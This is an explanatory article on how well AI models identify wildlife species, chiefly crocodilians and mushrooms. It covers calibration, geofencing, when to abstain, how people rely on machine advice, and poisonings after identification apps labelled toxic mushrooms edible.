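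The model named 379 reptiles correctly. If all of them had been crocodilians, it would have been right on about 57% of the crocodilians, so it got the exact species wrong in at least four out of ten crocodilian pictures. The true error rate is almost certainly higher, since some of the correct answers must have been for lizards, snakes or turtles.

### Few photographs and new names

Paez Salamanca counted how many photographs of each species iNaturalist has worldwide and looked up the year in which zoologists formally described it. Accuracy rose with the number of photographs, as it does in models trained on web captions, but mostly only once a species had hundreds or thousands of them. It was lower for recently described species. He fitted both effects at once with this formula, in which p is the probability of a correct answer:

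ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁R + b₂D + b₃RD

R is the logarithm of the number of photographs and D is the year of description, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For reptiles, b₁ is 0.572, b₂ is −1.172 and b₃ is −0.433.

Suppose the model names a typical reptile correctly 10% of the time. If a species' number of photographs is one standard deviation above average, its odds of being named correctly are e^0.572, or about 1.8, times as high, which raises the rate to about 16%. If a species has an average number of photographs but was described one standard deviation later than average, its odds are about 0.31 times as high, which lowers the rate to 3%. Extra photographs hardly help these recently described reptiles, because with the last term included, the same increase in photographs multiplies their odds by only e^(0.572 − 0.433), or about 1.15.

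Old names may be part of the reason. When zoologists split a species in two, older photographs and books keep the old name. In Paez Salamanca's fieldwork, ChatGPT identified a porcupine species described in 2025 as the species it used to belong to. A model could easily call a West African crocodile a Nile crocodile for the same reason. The year of description would not reveal that problem, though, because the West African crocodile got its scientific name in 1807 but was only recently recognized as a separate species.

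The formula describes an association, and species with few photographs may also be harder to tell from their relatives. The coefficients are only a rough guide because the analysis weighted answers marked high confidence four times as heavily as those marked low, and many species appeared in several pictures.

The estimates for poorly photographed species, in the last column of the table, are even less reliable. They are supposed to describe species near the bottom tenth by number of photographs, yet in every group except reptiles they are higher than the average for all pictures. Weighting by confidence cannot explain this, because the weighted average for mammals could be at most 23%, even if every high-confidence answer was right. A curve that rises with the number of photographs cannot start at 41% and average 23% unless most of the pictures show the very rarest species. The figures may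 actually describe species near the top of the list, but either way, the 41% is not a reliable estimate of the model's accuracy on rare mammals.

### Models built for wildlife

Specialised models can do much better on the animals they were designed for. One such model, TropiCam-AI, identifies mammals and birds in the canopy of tropical American forests. According to laSexta's *Un algoritmo de IA identifica especies arbóreas en la Amazonia*, it is 95% accurate and was trained on more than 180,000 camera-trap pictures from four countries and 54,000 pictures from iNaturalist.

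This is ten times GPT-5.2's score in the Colombian test, but the tasks were very different. TropiCam-AI chooses among 84 categories, 21 of them genera, families or orders, while GPT-5.2 had to give the exact names of 1,690 species without a list. According to Mongabay's *Most wildlife AI focuses on the ground* (2026), TropiCam-AI gives a broader name when it cannot identify the species. For example, it could place a spider monkey species missing from its training data in the right genus.

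A model that is unsure of the species can still identify the genus by adding up probabilities. Suppose it gives 45% to American crocodile, 40% to Nile crocodile and 15% to American alligator. No species reaches 50%, but the genus *Crocodylus*, which includes both crocodiles, has 85%. The model can then report a crocodile of uncertain species, which still distinguishes it from an alligator.

Sharma and Zhao (2026) write in *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet* that Google's SpeciesNet was trained on over 65 million camera-trap pictures and has more than 2,000 labels, including species, broader groups and "blank". It first draws a box around each animal it finds, then names what is inside. Separating these steps suits new places, since Beery and colleagues found that locating animals transfers better to them than naming animals does.

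Conservation groups already use SpeciesNet widely. Google Research's *Where wild things roam* mentions pumas and ocelots in Colombia and cassowaries in Australia, and Google's *How our open-source AI model SpeciesNet is helping to promote wildlife conservation* describes a Colombian camera network that has analysed tens of thousands of pictures. Wide use does not show how accurate the model is, and pumas and cassowaries are easier to recognise than two species of crocodile are to tell apart.

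BioCLIP 2 takes another approach, learning from pictures of species together with their places in the zoological hierarchy, so it can connect a rare species with its better-known relatives. According to NVIDIA's *The Largest Digital Zoo*, it covers more than a million species and learned to separate adults from young animals without age labels. That could help with hatchling crocodilians, though a model can separate hatchlings from adults without being able to tell a hatchling crocodile from a hatchling alligator. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in these claims, since it makes the chips on which BioCLIP 2 trained.

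All of these models need people who can supply correctly labelled pictures. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* warns that this need could leave rare and inconspicuous species out of automated identification altogether. It adds that fewer ecologists now have the field experience to check the results.

### Correcting a guess with the location

Knowing where someone took a photograph can make up for a lack of training pictures. The simplest method is a geofence, which rules out every species not known to occur in the country. In Sharma and Zhao's example, SpeciesNet will not output "lion" when the country is set to Australia, however high the classifier's score for it.

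Suppose a classifier gives a photograph from Louisiana 55% for Nile crocodile, 40% for American alligator and 5% for spectacled caiman. Removing the Nile crocodile leaves 45%, and dividing the remaining scores by that total gives 89% for alligator and 11% for caiman. The top answer is now probably right, although the picture and the model haven't changed.

Mentioning the country in a prompt restricts the answer much less than a geofence does. ChatGPT identified a small marsupial from a camera trap as a cacomistle, a relative of the raccoon that lives from southern Mexico to Panama, even though the user had said the animal was in Colombia. A geofence would have blocked the cacomistle, but the next name on the list could also have been wrong.

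A geofence for the whole United States also cannot separate American crocodiles from alligators, since both live there, but finer location data can. *Integrating images, sounds, citizen science and AI to assess the biodiversity* describes how Merlin, a bird identification app, combines the phone's position and the date with a large database of sightings. A similar system for crocodilians would favour alligators strongly in northern Florida and much less on Florida Bay.

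### Animals outside their range

A geofence will misname any animal that isn't on its list of local species. Nile crocodiles occasionally escape or are released in southern Florida, and a list of the state's established species might not include them. Suppose a classifier scores a photo of one as 90% Nile crocodile, 8% American crocodile and 2% American alligator. If the geofence removes the Nile crocodile and rescales the other scores, the result is 80% American crocodile and 20% alligator. A confident correct answer has become a fairly confident wrong one, and a user who sees only the final result can't tell that the classifier identified a Nile crocodile.

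A softer method multiplies each probability by how common the species is locally, as in the correction for prior shift. If one crocodile in 1,000 in the area is a Nile crocodile, the probability that the same picture shows one is only about 1%. Strong enough visual evidence can still outweigh the species' rarity, whereas a geofence excludes the right answer however clear the picture is.

Unexpected sightings are often the ones biologists most want to know about. The Indian Express' *Up in the sky, it's a bird, it's AI* notes that a bird outside its usual range may be a stray or an early sign of a changing climate. A filter that allowed only Brazilian birds would have blocked the false red-winged blackbird created by an AI editing tool, but also any real one.

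Filters can also preserve their own mistakes. If the list of local species comes from past records, and new records must pass the filter, a newly arrived species may never get onto the list.

Paez Salamanca suggests checking a model's candidate names against local species lists after it answers, and sending records from outside the known range to an expert. A wildlife agency in Florida could apply this advice by storing the classifier's answers with and without the location. When the two differ, as they would for the Nile crocodile, someone could look at the scales on the animal's back.

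## Whether a model can tell when it is unsure

A wildlife agency could use a model's confidence to decide which photographs to send to an expert. This confidence is either the highest softmax probability or a percentage that a vision-language model writes beside its answer. It often rises and falls with accuracy, but it tends to be too high. It can also stay high for animals that are not in the model's list of categories and for photographs that hide the features an expert would check.

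### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, it should be right on about 80% of the photographs where its confidence is 80%. One photograph is not enough to test this, so researchers sort many photographs into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The table shows this comparison for an imaginary classifier that labels 200 photographs as crocodile or alligator.

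| Confidence | Photographs | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 11 (55%) | 0 points |
| 60–70% | 20 | 65% | 12 (60%) | 5 points |
| 70–80% | 40 | 75% | 26 (65%) | 10 points |
| 80–90% | 40 | 85% | 30 (75%) | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 80 | 96% | 68 (85%) | 11 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the photographs:

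calibration error = sum over bins of (share of photographs in bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here it is 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 11 = 8.9 percentage points, which appears in research papers as 0.089. The classifier is overconfident because its accuracy is lower than its confidence in every bin but the first.

Small bins make this measure unreliable. A classifier that is right 65% of the time will often get between 11 and 15 photographs right out of 20, so the 12 correct answers in the second bin are not evidence of overconfidence. Confidence scores can also be useless even when the calibration error is low. If the classifier assigned its overall accuracy of 73.5% to every photograph as its confidence, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could use those scores to tell which 53 photographs it got wrong.

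*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated, a pattern that may not hold for later designs. The paper's simplest remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number, T, before the softmax. Researchers choose T using labelled pictures kept out of training, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains. With T = 2, probabilities of 60% for crocodile, 37% for alligator and 3% for lizard become 50%, 39% and 11%. Crocodile still comes first, so accuracy does not change.

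### High confidence in a name that cannot be right

ImageNet has no class for the American crocodile, but a classifier trained on it can still be very confident in a wrong label for one. In a clear picture, the tapering snout and visible tooth might produce a score of 12 for "African crocodile", 8 for "American alligator" and 0 for each of the other 998 classes. The softmax then gives "African crocodile" a probability of 98%. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because every training picture is labeled with one of the 1,000 classes.

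Strong features can also raise confidence. Each score is a weighted sum of the features, so if we ignore the added constants, doubling every feature doubles one class's lead over another. Between two classes, a lead of 2 gives 88% confidence and a lead of 4 gives 98%. An unfamiliar animal with very conspicuous scales and teeth could therefore receive higher confidence than a typical member of the class.

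In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected ordinary photographs that cause errors of this kind. For ImageNet-A, they downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes and discarded those that a ResNet-50 identified correctly or for which it gave the right class a probability above 15%. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed this filter, and the researchers picked 80 of those by hand. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% of the whole set right, while the researchers estimated that their graduate students would get about 90%.

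The American alligator is one of ImageNet-A's 200 classes. The classifier labeled several pictures of a swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". The researchers chose the classes so that any confusion between them would be a gross error, and the African crocodile is not among them. The dataset therefore cannot be used to measure how often a classifier mistakes an alligator for a crocodile.

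Their other collection, ImageNet-O, contains 2,000 images of things outside the classes the networks were trained on, all of which a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. It includes pictures of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which resembles ImageNet's "triceratops" class. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether low confidence could separate these images from ordinary ones. Guessing would score about 17% on their measure, and perfect separation would score 100%. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, and the best network, a vision transformer, scored 24.8%. Because the images were chosen to be ones ResNet-50 got wrong with high confidence, its score does not show how it would do on unfamiliar pictures in general. The transformer was not used to choose the images, however, and it still did poorly. All of these networks are old by current standards.

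### When to answer and when to refer

The engineer C. K. Chow derived a rule for when a classifier should practise abstention. Suppose a wrong name costs 1, a right name costs nothing, and a referral to an expert costs 0.1. If the top probability is p, the answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is also 1 − p. Answering is worthwhile when

1 − p ≤ 0.1, which means p ≥ 0.9

At 60% confidence, answering carries an average loss of 0.4, four times that of a referral. If the expert's time were more expensive, raising the loss from a referral to 0.3, the confidence threshold for answering would fall to 70%.

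One mistake may also be worse than the other. For someone counting rare crocodiles, missing one might carry a penalty of 5, while calling an alligator a crocodile might still carry a penalty of 1. If q is the probability of a crocodile, answering "alligator" has an expected penalty of 5q. When sending a photograph to the expert carries a penalty of 0.1, that answer is worthwhile only if q is at most 2%. Answering "crocodile" still requires q to be at least 90%, and every photograph in between goes to the expert.

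Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. The imaginary classifier is right on only 85% of the photographs in its top bin, so the average loss from answering on them is 0.15, more than the loss from a referral. The next table shows what happens as the threshold rises.

| Lowest confidence answered | Photographs answered | Accuracy on those | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 73.5% | 53 |
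| 60% | 180 | 75.6% | 46 |
| 70% | 160 | 77.5% | 40 |
| 80% | 120 | 81.7% | 30 |
| 90% | 80 | 85.0% | 24 |
| Nothing answered | 0 | – | 20 |

A higher threshold raises accuracy but leaves more work for the expert. With this classifier, sending everything to the expert has the lowest total cost. If the classifier's accuracy in the top bin matched its average confidence of 96%, only about three of those 80 answers would be wrong, and the total cost at a threshold of 90% would be about 15.

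With two classes, temperature scaling changes the model's confidence percentages but not the order of the photographs when ranked by confidence. It can therefore correct the threshold, but it cannot make the 80 most confident answers more accurate.

### Recognising individual crocodiles from a drone

Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of free-ranging mugger crocodiles by applying deep learning methods*, used a confidence threshold to recognise individual muggers. The pattern of bony plates on a mugger's back differs from animal to animal, like a fingerprint. Desai flew a drone about three metres above basking muggers in Gujarat, India, and filmed each one for 30 seconds (Krishnan, *Identifying Mugger Crocodiles Using Drones*, 2023).

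Researchers trained a YOLO-v5l network on 88,000 images of 143 individual mugger crocodiles from 19 places. The network draws a box around the animal and scores how closely it resembles each of the 143. These scores do not have to sum to 100%, so they can all be low at once. If none reaches the threshold, the program marks the animal as unknown.

At a threshold of 0.84, the program re-identified 88.8% of the known muggers and marked 89.6% of the unfamiliar ones as unknown. It wrongly matched the other 10.4% to known animals. The reliability of a match therefore depends on the share of photographs that show unfamiliar animals. Given 500 photographs of known muggers and 500 of unfamiliar ones, the program would make about 444 correct matches and 52 false ones. Given 100 of known muggers and 900 of unfamiliar ones, it would make about 89 correct matches and 94 false ones, so just over half of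 its matches would be wrong. With a higher threshold, the program would make fewer false matches but miss more of the known animals.

The network separates individual animals rather than species. It marked every gharial and saltwater crocodile in the test as unknown, which Krishnan describes as detecting other species with 100% accuracy. But it also marked most unfamiliar muggers as unknown, so an "unknown" result does not show that an animal belongs to another species. If the network marked an alligator as unknown, a biologist would learn only that the animal was probably not one of the 143 muggers.

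The program also works less well when an image is dark, when it shows several animals, or when water covers some of the plates. Karthikeyan Vasudevan, a researcher at another Indian laboratory, cautioned that it needs testing on large populations, in which individuals may differ less.

### Settling for "crocodilian"

Adding up probabilities also works for groups broader than a genus. If a classifier gives a photograph 55% for crocodile, 43% for alligator and 2% for monitor lizard, the probability of a crocodilian is 98%. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) describes a rule called climbing, which starts from the most likely class and moves to broader ones until the probability passes the threshold. The paper gives a medical example in which the most likely type of tumour has a probability of 33%. An ordinary threshold would reject the case, even though the classifier's probabilities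 strongly indicate a malignant tumour.

Chow's calculation also works for broader names. Suppose a correct but vague answer carries a penalty of 0.05 because it is less useful. "Crocodilian" then has an expected penalty of 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 1, or about 0.07, compared with 0.10 for a referral and 0.45 for "crocodile". The broader name might be enough for someone deciding whether to put up a warning sign at a lake, but it is almost useless to someone counting crocodiles on Florida Bay, where the photograph should go to an expert.

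*Confident AI* (2022) points out that climbing to a broader category can correct a wrong answer and never makes a correct one wrong. If the classifier gave 55% to "African crocodile" and 43% to "American alligator" but the animal was an American crocodile, "crocodilian" would be correct although both species names would be wrong. But climbing would not help if "African crocodile" had 98%, because the classifier would give that species name as its answer.

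The same paper offers an alternative that needs no hierarchy. The model lists the most likely classes until their combined probability passes the threshold. In the paper's example, a Toyota sedan at 61%, a Honda sedan at 23% and a Toyota coupe at 9% add up to 93%. In southern Florida, a list such as "American crocodile or spectacled caiman" could be more useful than "crocodilian".

Models get broader names right more often. In *RealBirdID* (2026), Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues asked vision-language models to name birds from 3,442 species. GPT-5 got the species right for 10.4% of the photographs and the genus for 45.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 12.7% and 52.8%. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), 18 models averaged 12.3% on the scientific name, 24.7% on the genus, 38.2% on the family and 72.5% on the phylum. The phylum score is less impressive than it looks,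 because half the images show chordates (the phylum that includes all vertebrates), so answering "Chordata" every time would score 50%. Crocodiles and alligators belong to different families, and even the best model named the family correctly only 61.2% of the time. These figures compare accuracy at different levels of detail, so they do not measure whether a model would switch to a broader name at the right moment.

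### Confidence in words

Users of commercial vision-language models often cannot see the underlying probabilities, but they can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares these percentages with accuracy. The table shows results on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions about images from many academic subjects.

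| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion weights | 53.8% | 0.392 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion weights | 38.7% | 0.496 |

If the smallest model was overconfident in every bin, its stated confidence averaged about 88%, more than twice its accuracy. OpenAI's o3 was much better calibrated, which Xuan and colleagues attribute to its training to reason with images. But its calibration error was 0.242 on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. Calibration was also worse for pictures than for text. When the researchers presented the same mathematical problems in both forms, GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.111 with pictures and 0.007 with text.

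One response is to train models to state better percentages. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give one confidence for what it detects in the picture and another for its reasoning, then combines them:

overall confidence = 2 × seeing × reasoning / (seeing + reasoning)

A model might assign 90% confidence to the rule that a visible fourth tooth indicates a crocodile, but only 30% to the pale spot on the jaw being a tooth. The harmonic mean of the two is 45%, lower than the simple average of 60%, so high confidence in the rule cannot fully make up for a poor view of the animal.

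*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models with this training on ten sets of image questions. The training cut the average calibration error from 0.432 to 0.116 in a model with 4 billion weights and from 0.402 to 0.081 in one with 8 billion. But each model's average confidence rose slightly when it could not access its own written reasoning. Replacing the smaller model's description of the picture with a different one left its confidence almost unchanged in 82% to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% before the training. Words such as "wait" in the reasoning did not consistently lower confidence either.

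Yang and colleagues point out that a model can achieve a low calibration error by learning how often it is right on each kind of question. Such a model might report 80% for every crocodilian, whether or not the jaw is visible. Their experiments do not prove that this happened, because the model also had the picture and could have based its confidence on that. However, they cite another study in which confidence barely changed when the images were degraded.

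The training made confidence more useful for deciding which answers to check. In the smaller model, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 54% to 76%. Random confidence scores would give 50%.

### Photographs that cannot be identified

Many tests, including the Colombian one, require a name for every animal, so they don't show whether a model would decline to answer when a photograph doesn't show enough to identify the animal. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) introduces a test built from unedited photographs in which half the questions have no reliable answer. In about half of the unanswerable cases the relevant detail is too small or unclear, and in 44% something hides it. Photographs of distant or half-submerged crocodiles have the same problems.

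The researchers first asked each question directly. They then asked whether a viewer could reliably answer it from the image.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined when asked directly | Unanswerable questions rejected when asked about the image | Answerable questions accepted when asked about the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 11.4% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
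| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |

The three commercial models declined an average of 16.3% of the unanswerable questions when asked directly and rejected 94.9% when asked about the image. These are their companies' smaller models, so the largest ones may behave differently.

When asked about the image, models reject some good photographs as well as bad ones. Suppose 20 of 100 crocodilian photographs are unidentifiable. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.4 mini would reject about 18 of those and 8 of the 80 good ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 would reject all 20, but also about 49 good ones. *VisionTrap* (2025) reports an extreme case in which LLaVA flagged 96.7% of unanswerable questions but also almost all the answerable ones.

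The models' internal features often contain information about whether a question can be answered. In a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, He and Chen found a pattern in a late layer that ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one about 90% of the time, even when they asked the question directly. They suspect that ordinary training rewards giving an answer whether or not the picture supports it. Extra training on when to decline raised the share of correct decisions from 56.7% to 86.3%. AI models wrote and checked the questions, but a human reviewer confirmed 93 of a sample of 100.

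A question can also be unanswerable because the right option is missing, as when a photograph of an American crocodile comes with only the options "Nile crocodile" and "American alligator". *Dr. No* (2026) describes a test called MM-UPD that pairs such questions with answerable versions and gives credit only if the model handles both correctly. Its results need careful interpretation, because He and Chen could predict from the text alone which questions were answerable about 90% of the time.

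RealBirdID is closer to the crocodilian problem. Its 3,253 unanswerable photographs come from iNaturalist, where volunteers agreed on the genus at most and explained why they could not name the species. Their reasons included poor pictures, blocked views and species that can be told apart only by their calls. A young American or Morelet's crocodile could be just as hard to identify, even in a sharp photograph.

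Lawrence and colleagues measured whether 16 models were less confident on the unanswerable photographs than on the answerable ones. Confidence assigned at random would score 50%. The models scored between 39.2% and 53.2%, and only one exceeded 50%. The scores may be low partly because the birds in the unanswerable photographs were more familiar, which would have made the models more confident. Most of these photographs come from a small number of genera, and GPT-5 named the genus correctly for 58.6% of them, compared with 45.6% of the answerable ones.

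Telling a model what to do when it is unsure does not work reliably. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) includes prompts that tell a model to give a more general label, or "None", when it is unsure. In RealBirdID, the share of photographs that a model declined to identify ranged from 3% to 23% across prompts that had the same meaning but different wording, and the reasons models gave for declining were often wrong.

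### Calibration in a new place

A calibration error applies only to the collection of photographs on which it was measured. If the proportions of the two species later change greatly, a program that names a species only when it is at least 90% confident may still be wrong most of the time when it names the rarer one.

Reweighting the probabilities can correct for a new mix of crocodiles and alligators if the proportions are known, but not if the animals also look different. Suppose a classifier gives 90% confidence to its answers on equal numbers of clear portraits and photographs of floating animals, and is right on 90% of the portraits but only 60% of the floating animals. Overall, 75% of these answers are right. Temperature scaling could lower the reported confidence to 75%, but that would be too low for the portraits and still too high for the floating animals.

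The park would have to check its confidence threshold on its own photographs, scoring portraits and floating animals separately. Measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within three percentage points takes roughly 400 answers above the threshold in each group. If none of those photographs showed a Nile crocodile, the park still wouldn't know how confidently the classifier would misname one.

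## What happens when people act on machine identifications

A wrong identification does harm only if someone acts on it. A ranger who knows crocodilians may ignore a classifier that labels an alligator a crocodile, but a tourist has little reason to doubt it. Some of the best evidence on how people use such advice comes from dermatology, where doctors also must distinguish categories that look alike.

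### Doctors with good and bad advice

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 people from 41 countries to diagnose photographs of pigmented skin lesions. More than half were certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatologists in training or general practitioners. The pictures came in batches of 28, with four from each of seven categories. Participants diagnosed each picture first on their own, then with help from a convolutional network that was right about 80% of the time on a standard test.

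The form of the help made a large difference. When participants saw the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Their diagnoses did not improve when they saw a single probability that the lesion was malignant, or when they saw similar pictures with known diagnoses, which are one way to explain a classifier's answer. Participants spent about 16 seconds on a case with the similar pictures, compared with 5 with the probabilities, and they opened fewer of the pictures as the test went on.

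Participants were more likely to change their minds when the network gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. The least experienced changed 26.0% of their diagnoses and the most experienced 14.7%. The advice helped experts when they were unsure, but not when they were confident. The least experienced tended to accept contrary advice even when they had been confident.

In a further experiment with 155 participants, the researchers altered the network's advice. Wherever the network had given the right diagnosis the highest probability, they switched the probabilities so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis came first. The unaltered advice had raised accuracy by a median of 9.5 percentage points, and the altered advice lowered it by 6.3. Participants at every level of experience were vulnerable, including those with more than ten years of practice. Tschandl and colleagues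 conclude that the trust people need in order to benefit from good advice also exposes them to bad advice.

A classifier's real mistakes could be harder to reject than these random ones. Confusing an alligator with a crocodile is a plausible mistake, while a random diagnosis may not match the lesion's appearance at all.

*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reports a similar test of a newer model, PanDerm, with 41 clinicians. Seeing PanDerm's probabilities raised their accuracy from 69% to 80%. The least skilled gained 17 points and the most skilled 6. PanDerm alone scored 81%, so on average the clinicians added about as many errors to its answers as they removed. This average does not show how many of PanDerm's mistakes they caught, which is what matters if human review is meant to be a safeguard.

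### Apps and chatbots that name mushrooms

Most people who photograph a wild mushroom have much less training than these clinicians. Hodgson and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs*, tested three apps on pictures of 78 specimens that people had sent to a poisons centre and a botanic garden in Victoria, Australia. An expert on fungi confirmed the species. The table shows how often each app gave the right name.

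| App | All specimens | Poisonous species | Death cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

The ranking is uncertain because the confidence interval around Picture Mushroom's 44% runs from 0% to 95%. A wrong name also isn't always dangerous. If an app mistook a death cap for another deadly species, the answer would count as an error, but the user would still leave the mushroom alone, so these figures don't show how often the apps would have led someone to eat a poisonous mushroom.

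A later study in *npj Science of Food* tested 12 tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species, according to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. Accuracy dropped sharply when undergrowth hid part of the mushroom, the light was poor or the mushroom was still a young "button". The newspaper adds that the apps rank several species internally but show the user only one name, without indicating any uncertainty.

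For a forager, the most serious error is labelling a poisonous mushroom edible. *Chatbot říká, že je houba jedlá. Vážně byste mu věřili?*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, describes a benchmark by Quesma that measured this error on 1,040 photographs. The best vision-language models labelled 11% to 12% of the poisonous mushrooms edible, and Grok 4.6 labelled 28% edible. In a much smaller test by a Polish website, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity agreed on only one of six mushrooms. The testers found Grok the most convincing and the least cautious.

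### Poisonings linked to identification tools

Global Times' *Boy almost dies after family eats poisonous mushrooms*, citing China News Service, describes a family of three who picked wild mushrooms on a mountain hike. An identification app labelled the mushrooms "non-toxic", so they cooked and ate them. All three fell ill, and the nine-year-old son developed acute liver failure. He recovered after eight days in hospital.

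The mushrooms looked like *Termitomyces*, a popular edible kind. A Chinese television report, *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* (张, 2026), apparently covers the same case. In it, mushroom specialist Wang Shouxian explains that a deadly lookalike, one of the amanitas, has a ring around its stem and a cup at its base. The white *Termitomyces* has no ring, and a long root-like growth connects it to an insect nest in the soil. Wang warns that phone photographs can miss such details. A picture taken from above may show only the cap, just as a picture of a floating crocodile doesn't show the fourth tooth.

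Hunter (2024), writing in the Washington Post, mentions two earlier cases in the United States. An Oregon family went to hospital in 2015 and an Ohio man became seriously ill in 2022, both after an app misidentified mushrooms. Hodgson and colleagues also report seeing more poisonings after apps identified poisonous species as edible. *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* (Yang, 2026) reports that poisoning specialists in France suspect AI identification is behind a jump in cases in autumn 2026.

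These reports show that people have come to harm after trusting an app, but not how often. The French link is still only suspected, and the number of poisonings varies a lot from year to year. Centrum.cz reports between 122 and 281 hospital admissions a year in the Czech Republic over the past six years, and its journalists found no confirmed Czech case of someone following a chatbot's advice. In Victoria, nearly half of the 2025 calls to the poisons centre about mushrooms involved children under five, who were presumably not using an app.

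People also made such mistakes long before apps existed. Claypool's *Unreliable AI Tools Generate Mushroom Misinformation* cites an average of about 7,400 mushroom poisonings a year in American records that begin in 1999. Of the 133,700 cases in those records, about 700 caused significant harm and 52 were fatal. Poisoning records don't include people who threw away a dangerous mushroom because an app warned them.

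The French health and safety agency ANSES advises people not to eat mushrooms that only an app has identified. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (2026), a medical review that reports this advice, adds that a reassuring answer may delay treatment. The Chinese family did not go to hospital until the early hours of the next day, when their vomiting returned, but the news report does not say whether the app's answer influenced that decision.

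### Why the cost of an error matters more than average accuracy

Chow's rule for deciding when a classifier should answer also applies to eating. Suppose that eating a poisonous mushroom is 1,000 times as bad as throwing away an edible one. If p is the probability that the mushroom is poisonous, eating it has an expected cost of 1,000p and discarding it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Eating is the better choice only if

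1,000p < 1 − p, which means p < 1/1,001, or about 0.1%

A forager who is 99% sure that a mushroom is edible should therefore throw it away. The next table applies the same losses to three imaginary tools and a basket of 1,000 mushrooms, of which 100 are poisonous. It assumes the forager eats whatever the tool labels edible.

| Tool | Poisonous, labelled edible | Edible, labelled poisonous | Accuracy | Total cost |
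|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2 | 18 | 98% | 2,018 |
| Cautious | 0 | 300 | 70% | 300 |
| Labels everything poisonous | 0 | 900 | 10% | 900 |

The most accurate tool does the most harm. Even the tool that labels everything poisonous, and so is right only 10% of the time, does less than half as much harm.

Quesma's results are far from meeting the 0.1% limit. Suppose again that a tenth of the mushrooms are poisonous, and that a model labels 11% of the poisonous ones as edible but makes no mistakes on the edible ones. Out of 1,000 mushrooms, it would label 911 as edible, and 11 of these, or 1.2%, would be poisonous. This is twelve times the limit. The factor of 1,000 is only an illustration, but even a factor of 100 would give a limit of about 1%, which the model would still exceed.

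Showing that a tool was safe enough would also take a large test. If a tool labelled 3,000 mushrooms edible and all of them were, the true share of poisonous mushrooms among those it labels edible could still be as high as 0.1%.

Some apps already avoid giving a single name when their scores are low. *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys* reports that the plant app Flora Incognita gives no name when its best score is below 0.2 and several names when it is between 0.2 and 0.7. Those thresholds may be reasonable for a botanist who can check the suggestions against the plant, but a score of 0.7 would be far too low for someone about to eat the plant.

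Medical tools can be designed to account for some errors being worse than others. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that specialist clinics saw after an AI assessment. The tool detected most of the cancers, but its diagnosis matched the laboratory's in only 28.6% of cases. The study suggests that the photographs were probably worse than those used to train the tool. It also explains that the tool may report a melanoma even when the estimated chance is only 5%, because missing a melanoma is much worse than examining a harmless mole. This makes missed cancers less likely, but it lowers accuracy and can lead to unnecessary treatment.

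With crocodilians too, some mistakes are far more dangerous than others. A swimmer should stay out of the water whether the animal is a crocodile or an alligator, so confusing the two hardly matters, but mistaking either for a log could be fatal.

### Naming the snake after a bite

Doctors who treat snakebites often do not know which species was responsible, and a photograph could help them identify it. In *Supervised Learning Computer Vision Benchmark for Snake Species Identification From Photographs*, Durso, Moorthy and colleagues (2021) ran a public competition to build a classifier for 45 species, most of them North American. The winning program trained on about 82,600 photographs from two wildlife-recording websites and Flickr. It correctly identified the species in 87% of photographs held back from the same collection and 84% of photographs that people later posted on iNaturalist.

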